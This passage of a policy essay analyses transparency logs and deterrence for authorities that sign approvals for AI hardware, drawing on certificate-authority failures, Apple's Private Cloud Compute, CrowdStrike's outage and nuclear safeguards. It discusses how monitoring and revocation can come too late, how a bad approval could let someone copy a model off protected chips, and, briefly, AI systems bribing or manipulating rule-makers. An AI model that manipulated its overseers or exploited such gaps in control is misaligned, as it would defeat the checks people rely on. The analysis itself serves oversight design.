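CT plays no part in withdrawing a certificate. Tong (2025) asked on a mailing list, in *The impact of MitM attack in CT*, how long it usually takes to remove a fraudulent certificate. Laurie answered that this was a question about CAs and browsers, and pointed to DigiNotar as a case study.

The Baseline Requirements, which CAs and browser makers agree on in the CA/Browser Forum, set two deadlines for revoking a certificate. A CA must revoke within 24 hours if, for example, the certificate's private key has leaked, the customer says that nobody authorised the request, or evidence shows that the CA cannot rely on its check of who controls the site. For most other faults, such as inaccurate details, the CA should revoke within 24 hours and must do so within five days. Both periods generally start when the CA learns of the problem, so the deadlines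 limit $r$ but not the other delays.

Fina revoked the last three certificates about 18 hours after Cloudflare notified it. One of them had been valid for 102 days by then. The CA had revoked the other nine of the 12 certificates before the public reports, five of them within 33 minutes of issuance, including one after 59 seconds. Revocation itself takes very little time, so most of the 18 hours must have gone on something else.

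Revoking a certificate also does not protect users until their browsers receive the revocation. The traditional methods are a certificate revocation list (CRL), which the CA publishes, and the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), which lets a browser check a single certificate with the CA. Kong and colleagues write that browsers have largely abandoned both because they were slow and revealed which sites people visited. Browser makers now collect revocations themselves and push them to their users. Chrome's version, CRLSets, covers only a small share of revoked certificates because a full list would be large.

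Pushed lists let the browser maker act without the CA. Microsoft started blocking Fina's certificates about nine hours after Cloudflare's notice and almost nine hours before Fina revoked them. Cloudflare still advised administrators to check their own machines, because a revocation does not reach every system at once.

OCSP depends on the records of the CA that made the mistake. DigiNotar's server answered "good" when a browser asked about a certificate that the company had no record of, including the one for Google's sites. On 1 September 2011, DigiNotar changed the server to treat every unknown certificate as revoked. A malicious CA could go further and tell some users that a revoked certificate is still valid, which Kong and colleagues call a zombie certificate attack. Under their proposed system, monitors would jointly sign the revocation data and send it out daily or hourly, so that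 no CA could give different users different answers. An AI signing authority that had knowingly approved something harmful would also have a reason to delay revocation, so another body needs the power to add approvals to the blocked list.

The disruption that revocation causes can also make people hesitate, especially if they have lost trust in the authority as a whole. Laurie writes that when browsers stopped trusting DigiNotar's root keys, the Dutch could no longer sell cars, clear customs electronically or buy electricity on the international market, among other things, because DigiNotar had issued the certificates for these services. Hoogstraaten and colleagues record that the company's government certificates were not revoked until 28 September, almost a month after the Dutch state had publicly withdrawn its trust, and most of the remaining public ones not until 1 November. If every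 AI data centre in a country relied on one authority's signature, blocking that signature would stop them all, and officials might well be reluctant to do it. Blocking a single approval would be an easier decision, but it requires knowing which approvals are bad.

Expiry works without a decision by anyone. If an approval is valid for a time $V$ after activation, then

$$W = \min(V,\; m + n_1 + n_2 + r)$$

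Fina's certificates were valid for a year. Under the seven-day limit Apple has set for Merkle Tree Certificates, the one that lasted 102 days would have expired three months before anyone complained. The Baseline Requirements already let CAs leave revocation information out of certificates valid for seven days or less. The maximum validity period for ordinary certificates has been 200 days since March 2026 and will fall in steps to 47 days in 2029.

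Short certificate lifetimes help only if the next certificate is not also wrongly issued. The jabber.ru attacker obtained several certificates and might have gone undetected for longer by replacing the last one before it expired. Renewals of AI approvals should therefore go through the log and the same checks as new approvals. A signing system that renews any approval nobody has complained about would keep renewing a mistaken one for as long as nobody noticed.

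Revocation is hardest for offline devices. A pushed list cannot reach them, and an owner who wants to keep using a bad approval can simply disconnect the hardware, so $r$ has no upper limit. Expiry still works if the device has a clock that its owner cannot turn back, because the hardware stops unless it receives a new approval, online or by some other route, before the old one runs out. However, a bad approval with a seven-day lifetime can still be used for seven days, and a failure at the signing authority lasting longer than $V$ would also shut down compliant hardware.

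### A log for the software that runs Apple's AI

Apple already uses a transparency log to restrict where some AI requests can go. When an iPhone or Mac needs a larger AI model than it can run, it sends the request to Apple's servers. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains how the company wants to show that it cannot read the data. Each server can run only code that Apple has signed, and it reports a measurement of that code, in effect a hash. The user's device encrypts its request for a server only if the measurement matches a release in a public log. In the terms used for AI approvals, Apple is the signing authority, the logged release is the approval, and the user's device enforces it.

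Outsiders can see the measurement before they can see the software. Apple promised to publish the complete software images "within 90 days of inclusion in the log", or once the relevant software updates are available if that is sooner. The device waits only for the log entry, so a node could handle people's requests for up to 90 days before any outside researcher could inspect the program it was running. Apple may well publish much sooner, but the promise does not oblige it to.

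The measurement is still useful during that time. It commits Apple to one exact program, because an image that Apple cleaned up afterwards would not match. It also shows when a new release appears. But a researcher who sees a new hash on the first day cannot judge the entry until the image is available, so $n_2$ includes both the wait for the image and the time to examine it.

Apple offers tools to make the examination easier, including a simulated node that runs on a Mac, and pays researchers for important findings. But it publishes source code for only part of the security-critical software. For the rest, researchers have to work from the compiled program, which is slower.

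Apple also designed the system to prevent attacks on selected people. A relay run by another company hides the user's internet address, and the part of the request that Apple's routing equipment can read does not identify the sender. An attacker who controlled a few nodes should therefore be unable to steer a chosen person's data to them, and would have to attack widely, with a greater risk of discovery. Chrome's sampling of SCTs offers no such protection. These measures do not protect against a faulty release that runs on every node. If such a release leaked private data, Apple could not recover the data by withdrawing the release.

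A rule like Apple's would be much too loose for approvals of dangerous capabilities. It would let an authority log the hash of a specification, have hardware act on it the same day, and publish the text months later. Proof-checking hardware should accept an approval only if the full specification is already public and the log entry contains it or permanently points to it.

### The same certificate with and without a watcher

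Cloudflare's timeline provides figures for the sum. Fina issued the longest-lived of the certificates at 22:56 UTC on 24 May 2025. The first public post came 99 days later, Cloudflare declared an incident on 3 September, and Fina revoked the certificate at 06:13 the next morning. The time to notice includes the merge delay, which the timeline does not list separately.

For the watched case, suppose Cloudflare had received a working alert. The log publishes within one minute, the current limit for static logs. The alert arrives after three minutes, about the slowest first reaction that Scheitle and colleagues saw. Cloudflare's team then takes 69 minutes to judge the certificate, as it did after picking up the actual report, and Fina revokes it no faster than it actually did.

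| Delay | Unwatched, as it happened | Watched |
|---|---|---|
| Merge delay | included in the next row | 1 min |
| Time to notice | 99 days 6 h 27 min | 3 min |
| Time to judge | 2 days 6 h 45 min | 1 h 9 min |
| Time to revoke | 18 h 5 min | 18 h 5 min |
| Exposure window | 102 days 7 h 17 min | 19 h 18 min |

Noticing accounts for 97% of the window in the first case, and revocation for 94% in the second. With a full 24-hour MMD, the total for the watched case would be about 43 hours. A faster log barely helps an owner whose entries nobody watches. If the owner has a good monitor, quicker revocation helps most. Microsoft's block came 9 hours and 19 minutes after Cloudflare declared the incident. For devices that received it immediately, the window would have been about ten and a half hours.

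In the pathogen example, the order went out four hours after the hardware began to accept the approval. Even with an alert after three minutes, neither Fina's revocation nor Microsoft's block would have come in time. If another body could block the approval on every device within a minute, about as long as Fina took in its fastest case, the merge delay, alert and block would take five minutes in total. The specialists would then have 3 hours and 55 minutes to find the missing pathogen and agree that it mattered. Cloudflare's 69 minutes are a poor guide to how long that would take.

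## When the threat of exposure restrains a signing authority

If the authority was tempted to leave the pathogen out on purpose, the threat of exposure could deter it from doing so, and so prevent the order for that pathogen even where monitoring and revocation are too slow to stop it.

### What the signer weighs

The economist Gary Becker set out the standard analysis of such threats in 1968. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, a reprint of that article, assumes that people commit an offence if they expect more from it than from anything else they could do with their time. The expected utility of the offence is

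$$EU = p\,U(Y-f) + (1-p)\,U(Y)$$

Here $Y$ is what the offender gets out of it, including any satisfaction, $p$ the probability of conviction, $f$ the punishment expressed in money, and $U$ the function that turns money into utility. The offender keeps $Y$ even if convicted. For somebody who is indifferent to risk, the right-hand side reduces to $Y - pf$. Writing $G$ for the gain and $S$ for the sanction, and setting the value of staying honest at zero, abuse does not pay when

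$$G < pS$$

For a signing authority, $p$ is the probability $d$ that somebody recognises the approval as bad, multiplied by the probability $h$ that somebody then holds the authority responsible. Suppose a company offers an authority $2 million to leave a costly test out of a specification, and the authority would lose contracts worth $10 million if the government punished it.

| Situation | $d$ | $h$ | Expected sanction | Does a $2 million bribe pay? |
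|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few monitors, strict government | 20% | 80% | $1.6 million | yes |
| Good monitors, strict government | 90% | 80% | $7.2 million | no |
| Perfect monitors, reluctant government | 100% | 15% | $1.5 million | yes |

Under the strict government, better monitoring changes the signing authority's decision once $d$ exceeds 25%. No amount of monitoring is enough under the reluctant government, because the expected sanction is smaller than the bribe even if every bad approval is exposed.

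The inequality does not depend on how many people the approval could hurt. Becker counts that harm as part of society's loss, which he uses to work out how much enforcement is worth paying for. If the sanction is fixed, a signer who doesn't care about the victims makes the same calculation whether the missing test would have saved one life or a million. The sanction could grow with the harm, but some harms are larger than any sanction.

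Becker also shows that if offenders are indifferent to risk, society can deter them most cheaply with a tiny chance of being caught, $p$, and an enormous penalty, $S$, since catching people costs money and raising a fine costs almost nothing. $S$ can't be made large enough for this to work on a signing authority, which can lose no more than its position, its assets and its staff's liberty, so most of the deterrence has to come from $p$.

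### What studies of punishment have found

The probability of being caught, $p$, also seems to deter more than the severity of the punishment. Nagin's *Deterrence* (2017) restates this conclusion from his 2013 review. Young people in Florida face much harsher courts from their 18th birthday, but a careful study found no clear drop in their offending at that age. California's law imposing at least 25 years for a third serious offence reduced arrests by about 20% among people with two convictions, at a cost that probably far exceeded the benefit. In contrast, when police in Minneapolis roughly doubled their patrols at the worst street corners, calls about crime there fell by between 6% and 13%. *Criminal Deterrence* (Chalfin and McCrary, 2017), a review of the economics literature, likewise finds considerable evidence that crime responds to police and far less evidence that it responds to harsher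 punishment.

Nagin divides certainty into a series of probabilities, much like $d$ and $h$, and points out that nearly all the evidence concerns the first, the probability of apprehension. One possible reason is that an arrest already damages people's standing with family, friends and employers, whatever a court does later. Exposure might damage an authority's standing in the same way. If it cost the authority $1 million in lost business even without official punishment, the expected loss under the reluctant government would rise to $2.5 million, and the bribe would no longer pay.

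One of Nagin's examples suggests caution about applying this to signing keys. When German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force in September 1944, robberies rose sharply, but crimes like fraud changed much less. Abuse of a signing key is closer to fraud than to robbery, since it happens in an office, where no patrol would see it. A log may make such abuse somewhat more visible, and the signer already knows when signing that the entry will be public.

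The evidence on speed is thinner and more mixed. In *Classical deterrence theory revisited*, Abramovaite, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues compared 41 police areas in England and Wales between 1994 and 2008. Higher detection rates were associated with less burglary and theft, longer sentences were associated only with less burglary, and shorter waits for a court's decision were associated only with less theft. None of the three had a significant effect on violence. In their model, delay reduces the weight of a punishment by a discount factor, but the reduction is small over the periods in the certificate cases. Fina's certificate went unrevoked for 102 days. For an authority that discounts the future by 10% a year, a delay of that length makes the sanction only about 3% lighter.

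In *Swiftness and Delay of Punishment*, Dušek and Traxler (2024) tested whether faster punishment deters more, using tickets from speed cameras near Prague. Software randomly assigned 11,250 speeding tickets to be sent either within four days or later, typically after two to four weeks. Drivers who got a ticket became 34% to 44% less likely to speed, and the delay made no measurable difference. Tickets that a backlog had held up for months reduced speeding as much, though drivers were less likely to pay those on time. Most of the crime researchers they surveyed had expected delay to matter. The experiment measured how drivers behaved after a punishment, not how they responded to the threat of one, so it is only indirect evidence about an authority with a clean record. Still, it suggests that cutting the merge delay from a day to a minute would add little deterrence as long as the entry is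 certain to appear.

All these offenders were individuals, and the results for institutions are much weaker. *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) collected 265 studies of legal measures against corporate crime. Punishment tended to reduce offending, but few of the effects were statistically significant, and the less rigorous studies reported larger effects. Regulatory policy, which includes inspections, had a consistent effect only on individuals. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), a later analysis of 58 studies, found that regulatory policy was the only single measure that significantly deterred companies, though not in every type of study, and that combinations of measures did better. A 2021 handbook chapter, also called *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, concludes that fines work only briefly and only when they are very high, and describes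 the effects of regulatory sanctions on corporations as "wildly inconsistent".

People hold a signing authority's keys, and on this evidence a threat to them personally should restrain them more reliably than a threat to the organisation. Log entries should therefore identify which key-holders approved a specification, at least by a code that an investigator could later match to a name. If the log showed only a single institutional signature, each key-holder could hope that the blame would fall on the others.

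### Authorities that lost the browsers' trust

The most severe penalty a CA faces is removal from the browsers' lists of trusted authorities, since hardly anyone buys certificates that browsers reject. Browser makers have removed CAs several times.

The Chinese certificate authority WoSign had bought another authority, StartCom, without disclosing the purchase. Google's *Distrusting WoSign and StartCom Certificates* (2016) dates the company's investigation from 17 August 2016, when the software platform GitHub reported that WoSign had issued a certificate for GitHub's own site to one of GitHub's users. Schrauger's *The story of how WoSign gave me an SSL certificate for GitHub.com* describes how he found the fault by accident and asked a well-known security researcher to warn WoSign, but the warning apparently never arrived.

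The more serious charge was backdating. From 1 January 2016, CAs were no longer allowed to issue certificates that used SHA-1, an outdated hash function. In July 2016 an outside tester told Mozilla about a SHA-1 certificate dated 20 December 2015 that he had obtained only the week before. The investigators then examined 62 suspect certificates. Several contained SCTs, so Mozilla could compare the dates WoSign had written on them with the logs' timestamps, which WoSign could not choose. WoSign's dates were days earlier. The logs therefore provided evidence of backdating, although they did not start the case.

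Wilson (2016), who ran Mozilla's list of trusted certificate authorities, proposed rejecting WoSign certificates dated after 21 October 2016. The rule relied on WoSign's own dates, even though WoSign had falsified dates before, because too few certificates were in the logs at the time to check dates that way in general. To back up the rule, Mozilla threatened to remove WoSign completely if it backdated certificates again. Ristic (2017) explains that browsers tried to keep existing certificates working but could not do so reliably, which disrupted many innocent sites.

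The logs played a larger part in Symantec's case. After the test certificates of 2015, Google made Symantec log every new certificate from June 2016. *Does Certificate Transparency Break the Web?*, by Stark, Sleevi and colleagues, says Chrome imposed this requirement on particular CAs that had misissued certificates before applying it to all CAs. In January 2017 a researcher searching the logs found more improper certificates. Google eventually said that at least 30,000 certificates had been issued without adequate supervision, while Symantec admitted to 127. Chrome withdrew trust in stages, ending in October 2018.

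The later removals were about poor management. In March 2024, it emerged that Entrust, a large North American CA, had issued about 26,000 certificates without a required field. Entrust at first declined to revoke them. In June, Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new Entrust certificates, citing a pattern of failures and broken promises over several years. In May 2025, Google gave much the same reasons for dropping Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary. By then Chrome could use SCTs to enforce the cut-off, accepting these CAs' certificates only if a log had timestamped them before the deadline, so a CA could not escape the rule by backdating.

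| Authority | Fault | Time from discovery to loss of trust | Part played by the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| WoSign and StartCom | backdating, faulty checks, concealed ownership | 75 days to Google's announcement, just over a year to complete removal | confirmed the backdating |
| Symantec | poor supervision, improper test certificates | 21 months from the findings of January 2017 | supplied the first evidence |
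| Entrust | faulty certificates, slow revocation | about 8 months | kept the certificates open to inspection; incident reports were decisive |
| Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock | repeated breaches of the rules | no single discovery; 2 months from announcement to cut-off | as for Entrust |

Browser makers do carry out the threat to remove certificate authorities, and according to Educated Guesswork, Certificate Transparency helped bring about several removals. But the process takes months, and the authority's losses are limited. Symantec sold its certificate business to DigiCert in 2017 for about $950 million and a minority stake in the buyer. Mozilla allowed WoSign to apply for new root keys from June 2017 if it changed its operations and audits, according to the PKI Consortium (2016), an industry group.

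### Carelessness, abuse and what nobody can count

Of these cases, only WoSign's backdating was clearly deliberate. Browser makers removed the others for carelessness, or for handling their mistakes badly. Nobody chooses to make a mistake, but an authority does choose how much care to take. If a check costs $c$ and lowers the chance of a bad approval by $\Delta$, a self-interested authority will pay for it when

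$$c < \Delta\,pS$$

Suppose a second review costs $100,000 and cuts the chance of a faulty specification from 10% to 4%. With the few monitors of the earlier example, $pS$ is $1.6 million, and the review saves the authority an expected $96,000, which is less than it costs. With good monitors, $pS$ is $7.2 million, and the expected saving rises to $432,000. Exposure can therefore reduce mistakes too, and the removals are better evidence for this effect than for the deterrence of abuse. That evidence is still modest, since Symantec had further problems after its first exposure.

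There is no count of deterred abuses to show whether the threat of exposure restrains signing authorities. Nagin points out that police deter crime mainly by being present, and that arrest figures leave out the opportunities people passed up because the risk looked too high. Deterrence is even harder to measure for corporate crime because, as Simpson and colleagues note, it has no equivalent of the victim surveys that reveal unreported street crime. Wider logging also raises the number of bad certificates that people find, even if CAs are issuing fewer, so a rise in discoveries might mean more abuse or simply better monitors.

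Ristic thinks the record alone deters abuse, because a bad certificate stays public forever and an attacker can't know whether the victim is watching. That is plausible for a certificate authority with a reputation to protect, but jabber.ru's attacker evidently accepted the risk.

### Whom exposure restrains little

If a thief steals the signing key, or breaks in and uses it, the authority risks losing its contracts and reputation, but the thief does not. In the inequality, $S$ falls on the authority and $G$ goes to the thief. DigiNotar went bankrupt within weeks of its exposure, while the intruder had little to fear from the browser makers. The log is still useful for detection, because an authority that compares it with its own records will see an approval it never signed, provided the thief has not altered those records too. Forging a signature without the key would have the same effect,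 and in that case the authority might struggle to prove its innocence.

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Implications of Allowing Companies to Police Themselves* (2025) describes a model in which employees weigh their own prospective wealth against the risk that the firm detects and punishes them. An insider who plans to leave the country in a month can ignore anything that happens after that. Detection speed does matter for this person, because only the chance of discovery before departure counts towards $p$. An alarm raised after 99 days would be no deterrent, but one raised the same afternoon might be. Requiring several key-holders also helps, unless they can all leave together.

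When a state orders its own signing authority to approve something, the authority compares the penalty for refusing with the penalty for being found out, and the same government may control both. If the interception at jabber.ru was a lawful wiretap, as ValdikSS suspected, those behind it lost little more than the wiretap itself when it was exposed. Because of the log, officials who want to refuse can argue that the approval cannot stay secret. The strength of that argument depends on whether the government minds the publicity, and some governments would rather have a threatening capability known.

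Becker's condition also fails for anyone who has little left to lose. A company about to close, a regime about to fall or a group that welcomes its own destruction has an $S$ near zero. Punishment can create the same problem, because an authority that has already lost everything has no reason to behave during its last weeks with a working key. According to Ristic, the browser makers kept most of WoSign's existing certificates valid but reserved the right to revoke all trust, so WoSign still had something to lose. For a signing authority that approves dangerous capabilities, disabling the key at once would be safer than relying on the threat of further punishment.

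The last case is an authority whose removal would be too disruptive. By Google's count, Symantec had issued more than 30% of valid certificates in 2015, which largely explains why its removal took so long. Stark and colleagues add that users who see a certificate warning often click past it or switch to another browser, so a strict browser maker risks losing users to a lax one. A single national authority for AI hardware would be even harder to replace, and knowing this, it might reasonably put $h$ at 15% or less. The remedy is to make punishment possible without shutting down the data centres, either by having the hardware recognise a second authority's key in advance or by letting regulators dismiss the key-holders without retiring the key.

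### Liability when nobody can trace the harm

Liability law is the usual way to make offenders take the harm they cause into account, because compensation grows with the damage. Omohundro, in *Regulating AGI* (2025), argues that this will stop working for very capable AI. Victims need to know whom to sue, so a court must be able to establish who made a harmful system and who modified it. People have downloaded Meta's open Llama models more than a billion times and can retrain them on ordinary graphics cards. An attack using such a copy may be anonymous or look like somebody else's work, and a system that can break into computers can also erase the audit records. If the harm can't be traced, $p$ is close to zero and the size of the damages makes no difference.

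The argument is strong for copies running on uncontrolled computers, but Omohundro allows for an exception. Cloud providers could record hashes of the models they run and the content those models produce, and websites, drone makers and others could refuse anything without a reliable record of its origin. Liability would then work again within that tracked part of the internet. He would still rather prevent harm than assign blame afterwards, so he proposes the provable contracts that he and Tegmark described in 2023.

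A log of approvals records a step before the act itself, so it can help even when the act can't be traced. If nobody ever finds out who ordered a missing pathogen, the log still shows whose key signed the specification the device acted on, and when. The signing authority can therefore expect to answer for the gap in the specification even if the customer escapes. This holds only for hardware that rejects unlogged approvals, since a synthesis machine outside the scheme leaves no such trail.

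Even if a signing authority is blamed for an approval, it may not be liable for the harm. A court would have to find that the gap made the order possible, which could be difficult if several approved specifications would have let the order through or if nobody can establish which machine made the pathogen. The authority can also claim that its key was stolen, because the log identifies the key and not the person who used it. If the authority is a government body, the law may protect it, as many legal systems limit claims against regulators over decisions that involve judgement.

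Omohundro would also have people write the rules, partly through bodies such as NIST, the US standards institute, instead of making individual decisions, where AI systems could bribe or manipulate them. Rule-writers could be bribed or manipulated too, but they would make fewer decisions and could take longer over them and review them in public, which is an improvement. However, there would be more reason to corrupt each decision, since a single corrupted definition would apply to every device that accepts it.

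## When one approval is enough for irreversible harm

A single corrupted specification that every device accepts is the hardest case for a transparency log, because both the alarm and the punishment may come after the damage. The argument that logging is not enough in this case has four premises:

1. One approval can unlock the harm.
2. The harm happens before anyone can withdraw the approval.
3. Nobody can undo it.
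4. No sanction on the signer matches it.

If all four conditions hold, detection comes too late and deterrence is too weak, so somebody has to stop the approval before any hardware acts on it. It is less clear how often they hold together, because each holds for only some approvals.

### Steps that people can still stop

One reply is that an approval rarely does harm on its own. In the example of the incomplete pathogen list, the program placed its order at hour 5 and the monitor raised the alarm at hour 30. The specification had failed by hour 5, but the order alone could not infect anyone. A company still has to make and deliver the DNA, and somebody has to turn it into a virus, grow enough of it and release it. If delivery takes five days, the DNA arrives at hour 125. Revoking the approval at hour 40 does not cancel the order, but the company has 95 hours after the alarm to cancel it.

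Withdrawal is therefore only one way of stopping the harm. Let $\tau$ be the time from activation to the last moment at which an outsider can still stop it, and $q$ the time an outsider needs to do so after the alarm. People can prevent the harm if

$$m + n_1 + n_2 + q < \tau$$

The first three terms come from the exposure-window sum and cover publication, notice and judgement. In the example they add up to 29 hours and $\tau$ is 124 hours, both counted from activation at hour 1. The log did not prevent the order, but it is still useful here because synthesis companies learn from the alarm which pathogen to look for.

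The reply gets weaker as the attacker controls more of the remaining steps. An attacker with a private synthesis machine doesn't wait for a delivery that a company could cancel. Attackers who arranged a bad approval in advance would also have prepared everything else, so $\tau$ may include only the steps that need the approval itself.

Once someone has copied an AI model, there is almost nothing left to stop. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing AI chips in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that controls what goes in and out. Such a chip could encrypt a model so that only other approved chips can run it. An approval that lifted this rule would let somebody take the model out unencrypted. At 10 gigabits per second, a one-terabyte file takes about 13 minutes to copy, and after that nobody can be sure of having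 found every copy. Cloudflare spent 69 minutes judging what to do in the Fina case, about five times as long as the copying would take.

The number of chips matters too. In a companion report, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) estimate that getting round rules on AI development would take a large number of compromised chips, while extracting a powerful model might take only one. Physical tampering has to be done on each chip separately, whereas a bad approval works on every chip that accepts it.

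### Timely detection in nuclear safeguards

Nuclear inspectors have had to quantify the same comparison between the time needed to detect abuse and the time needed to do harm. A state that diverts material from a civilian programme still has to turn it into weapon parts, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) tries to detect the diversion before the state finishes. Its inspectors do not physically prevent diversion. *Adequacy of IAEA’s Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) quotes the standard safeguards agreement, which aims at timely detection and at "deterrence of such diversion by the risk of early detection".

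The IAEA safeguards glossary defines conversion time as the time a state needs to turn a given material into the metal components of a nuclear explosive. The estimates assume that the state has already built its facilities, tested the process with dummy parts and assembled the weapon's non-nuclear parts. This is the same cautious assumption as treating an attacker as fully prepared before the signature. The estimates don't include the time needed for transport and final assembly. Inspectors look for the loss of a "significant quantity", such as 8 kg of plutonium, which is roughly the amount at which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be ruled out.

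The table compares the agency's conversion times with the detection goals that Cochran cites for states where the agency had not ruled out undeclared nuclear activities.

| Material | Conversion time | Detection goal in 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Unirradiated compounds and mixtures of these | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
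| Low-enriched uranium, thorium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The intervals are shorter for material that needs less work to become a weapon. Cochran, a nuclear physicist, considers 7–10 days a reasonable estimate for turning metal into weapon components, partly because Los Alamos apparently needed nine days or less in 1945 to make the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb. He is puzzled that the detection goal for the same material is a month. A state that diverted metal the day after a monthly inspection could have its components ready nearly three weeks before the next one. He adds that actual inspections were less frequent than the goals required.

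Cochran's other objection, which concerns $q$, is that even a month is too short for diplomatic pressure to stop a state from building the weapon. In the 7–10 days needed when the state starts with metal, the agency's staff could not finish their report to its governing board, which would then have to inform the UN Security Council. An alarm can therefore meet the inspectors' standard for timeliness and still come too late for anyone to act on it.

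A signing authority's approvals could be sorted in the same way, by how much work remains between activation and harm, but nobody yet has a table of conversion times for them. The nuclear estimates rest on known chemistry and on a weapon that somebody built, whereas the time from a loophole to a disaster depends on what people and AI systems think of doing with it. A signer can also choose when to sign, such as the evening before a long holiday, much as a state can divert nuclear material just after an inspection.

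### A fault withdrawn after 78 minutes

A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike showed how little a quick withdrawal can achieve. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the company sent out an update to help its Windows software recognise new kinds of attack, and machines that loaded it crashed. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company withdrew the update at 05:27, after 78 minutes. Machines that connected later were not affected. The comparable time for Fina's certificate would have been more than 19 hours, even if somebody had been watching the log.

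By then the update had hit 8.5 million devices, according to Microsoft. *The worst IT catastrophe ever* (Doan and Day, 2024) reports this count and adds that it was under 1% of all Windows machines. In a statement quoted by GeekWire, Microsoft attributed the wide disruption to the number of critical services that use CrowdStrike.

The withdrawal came too late for many of these machines. CrowdStrike's *Tech Alert Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024) explains that some kept crashing and could not stay online long enough to receive the corrected file. Somebody had to start each of these in safe mode and delete the faulty file. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99% of its Windows sensors were back online by 29 July, ten days after the update. The time to revoke, $r$, was therefore just over an hour at the company and up to ten days or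 more on the machines. A bad approval could likewise disable the connection needed to deliver its revocation.

The faulty content had also passed CrowdStrike's automatic validator because of a bug. The company released the content partly because it trusted the validator and because earlier updates of the same type had worked. Afterwards it promised to send future updates to a small group of machines first. Proof-checking hardware should have a simpler and more reliable checker, but even a perfect checker would accept a specification with a gap.

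The case supports the argument's premise about timing much better than its premise about irreversibility, since nearly all the machines recovered. It provides no evidence about deterrence, because CrowdStrike had every reason to avoid the fault. Detection was also unusually easy because millions of computers crashed, whereas a specification that leaves out a pathogen goes unnoticed until somebody reads it carefully or uses the gap.

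### Penalties smaller than the harm

The deterrence condition $G < pS$ requires the expected penalty to exceed the signer's gain, not the harm. Probably no sanction matches the harm from the largest disasters, but that alone doesn't show that deterrence fails.

The limit on penalties matters more for the care an authority takes. Suppose an authority with assets of $50 million could pay $2 million for a review that lowers the chance of a $10 billion disaster by one percentage point. The review saves society an expected $100 million, but it saves the authority at most $500,000 because the authority cannot lose more than it has. A self-interested authority will therefore skip the review, even if it is certain to be held responsible for a disaster.

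Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, made this problem part of a general comparison between liability and rules set in advance. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983, published as a journal article in 1984), he names four factors that decide between them: whether the public authority or the private parties know more about the risk, whether those responsible could pay for all the harm, whether anyone would sue them, and what each system costs to run.

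Liability works well when the people who create a risk understand it best, can pay for the harm and expect to be sued, because they then take sensible precautions without a regulator's help. It is also often cheaper, since courts deal only with harm that has happened. Rules set in advance work better when the harm exceeds anyone's assets or victims can't sue. Shavell concludes that large hazards to health or the environment are among the activities that call for direct constraints. The approvals discussed here closely fit that description, and the worst disasters might leave no working courts.

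Regulators, however, often know too little. In Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, neither liability nor regulation alone reduces risk by the right amount, and using both is generally best. A signing authority has the same weakness as a regulator, because its approvals are also rules set in advance. If it understands a new kind of AI program less well than the developer does, it can approve a bad specification in good faith. A further check before activation helps only if the people doing it know something the authority missed. Penalties are still worth keeping, because they can make the authority more careful about what it sends to that check.

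Petrie and colleagues think hardware enforcement is most useful where ordinary deterrence fails, as with terrorists who don't fear punishment and states strong enough to resist it.

Even good deterrence leaves a small chance of failure each time, and this chance adds up. If an authority signs 200 dangerous approvals and each has a 0.1% chance of leading to a disaster, the chance of at least one is

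$$1-(1-0.001)^{200} \approx 18\%$$

Such a record might be acceptable for website certificates, because browser makers have replaced several failed certificate authorities and the web has kept working. Society can learn from those failures and improve the system, but if a failure does harm that can't be repaired, the improvement may come too late to matter.

### Whether a caught cheat keeps the gain

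Cryptographers distinguish precisely between catching a cheat and stopping one. In secure multiparty computation, several parties calculate a result from their private data without sharing that data with each other. For example, two companies could learn which of them bid higher without revealing either amount. Researchers had usually designed protocols either for participants who follow the rules but may try to learn the others' data, or for participants who may break the rules in any way. In 2007, protection against the second type was too slow for most practical uses.

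Aumann and Lindell, in *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (2007), introduced a type of adversary between the semi-honest and the malicious. A covert adversary is willing to cheat but wants to avoid being caught. Their examples were companies and political institutions for which the embarrassment would be too damaging. A log of approvals relies on the same assumption, that the people approving want to avoid exposure. Aumann and Lindell's protocols guarantee that the honest parties will detect an attempt to cheat with a probability of at least $\varepsilon$, called the deterrence factor.

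One of their methods works like a spot check. One party prepares an encrypted version of the calculation, called a garbled circuit, and could cheat by preparing a different calculation, so it has to send two versions. The other party picks one at random to be opened and inspected, and uses the other. If one version is false, it has an even chance of being opened, so $\varepsilon = 1/2$. With ten versions, nine of which are opened, $\varepsilon$ rises to $9/10$.

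Aumann and Lindell give three definitions of increasing strength. The weakest lets a cheater see what is at stake before deciding whether to cheat. They see this as a drawback, because a cheater could wait for an occasion that is worth the risk. A signing authority can do this, since it knows what an approval is worth to it before it signs.

In the intermediate definition, called "explicit cheat", a participant must decide whether to cheat without seeing the others' data. If it cheats, it gets all that data, and everyone finds out with probability $\varepsilon$, so a cheater may lose its reputation but keep what it stole. Under the strongest definition, "strong explicit cheat", a cheater learns nothing if the honest parties catch it. When $\varepsilon = 1$, a cheater under the intermediate definition is always caught but still gets all the data, whereas the strongest definition gives the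 same protection as a protocol built to withstand participants who will do anything.

Combining this with Becker's inequality shows how much the detail is worth. Suppose that exposure always leads to the sanction $S$, so that $\varepsilon$ takes the place of $p$. If a caught cheat keeps the gain, cheating is worth $G - \varepsilon S$ on average. If a caught cheat gains nothing, it is worth $(1-\varepsilon)G - \varepsilon S$. Setting each to zero gives the largest gain that the threat can outweigh:

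$$G = \varepsilon S \qquad\text{and}\qquad G = \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\,S$$

For a sanction of $10 million, the limits are as follows.

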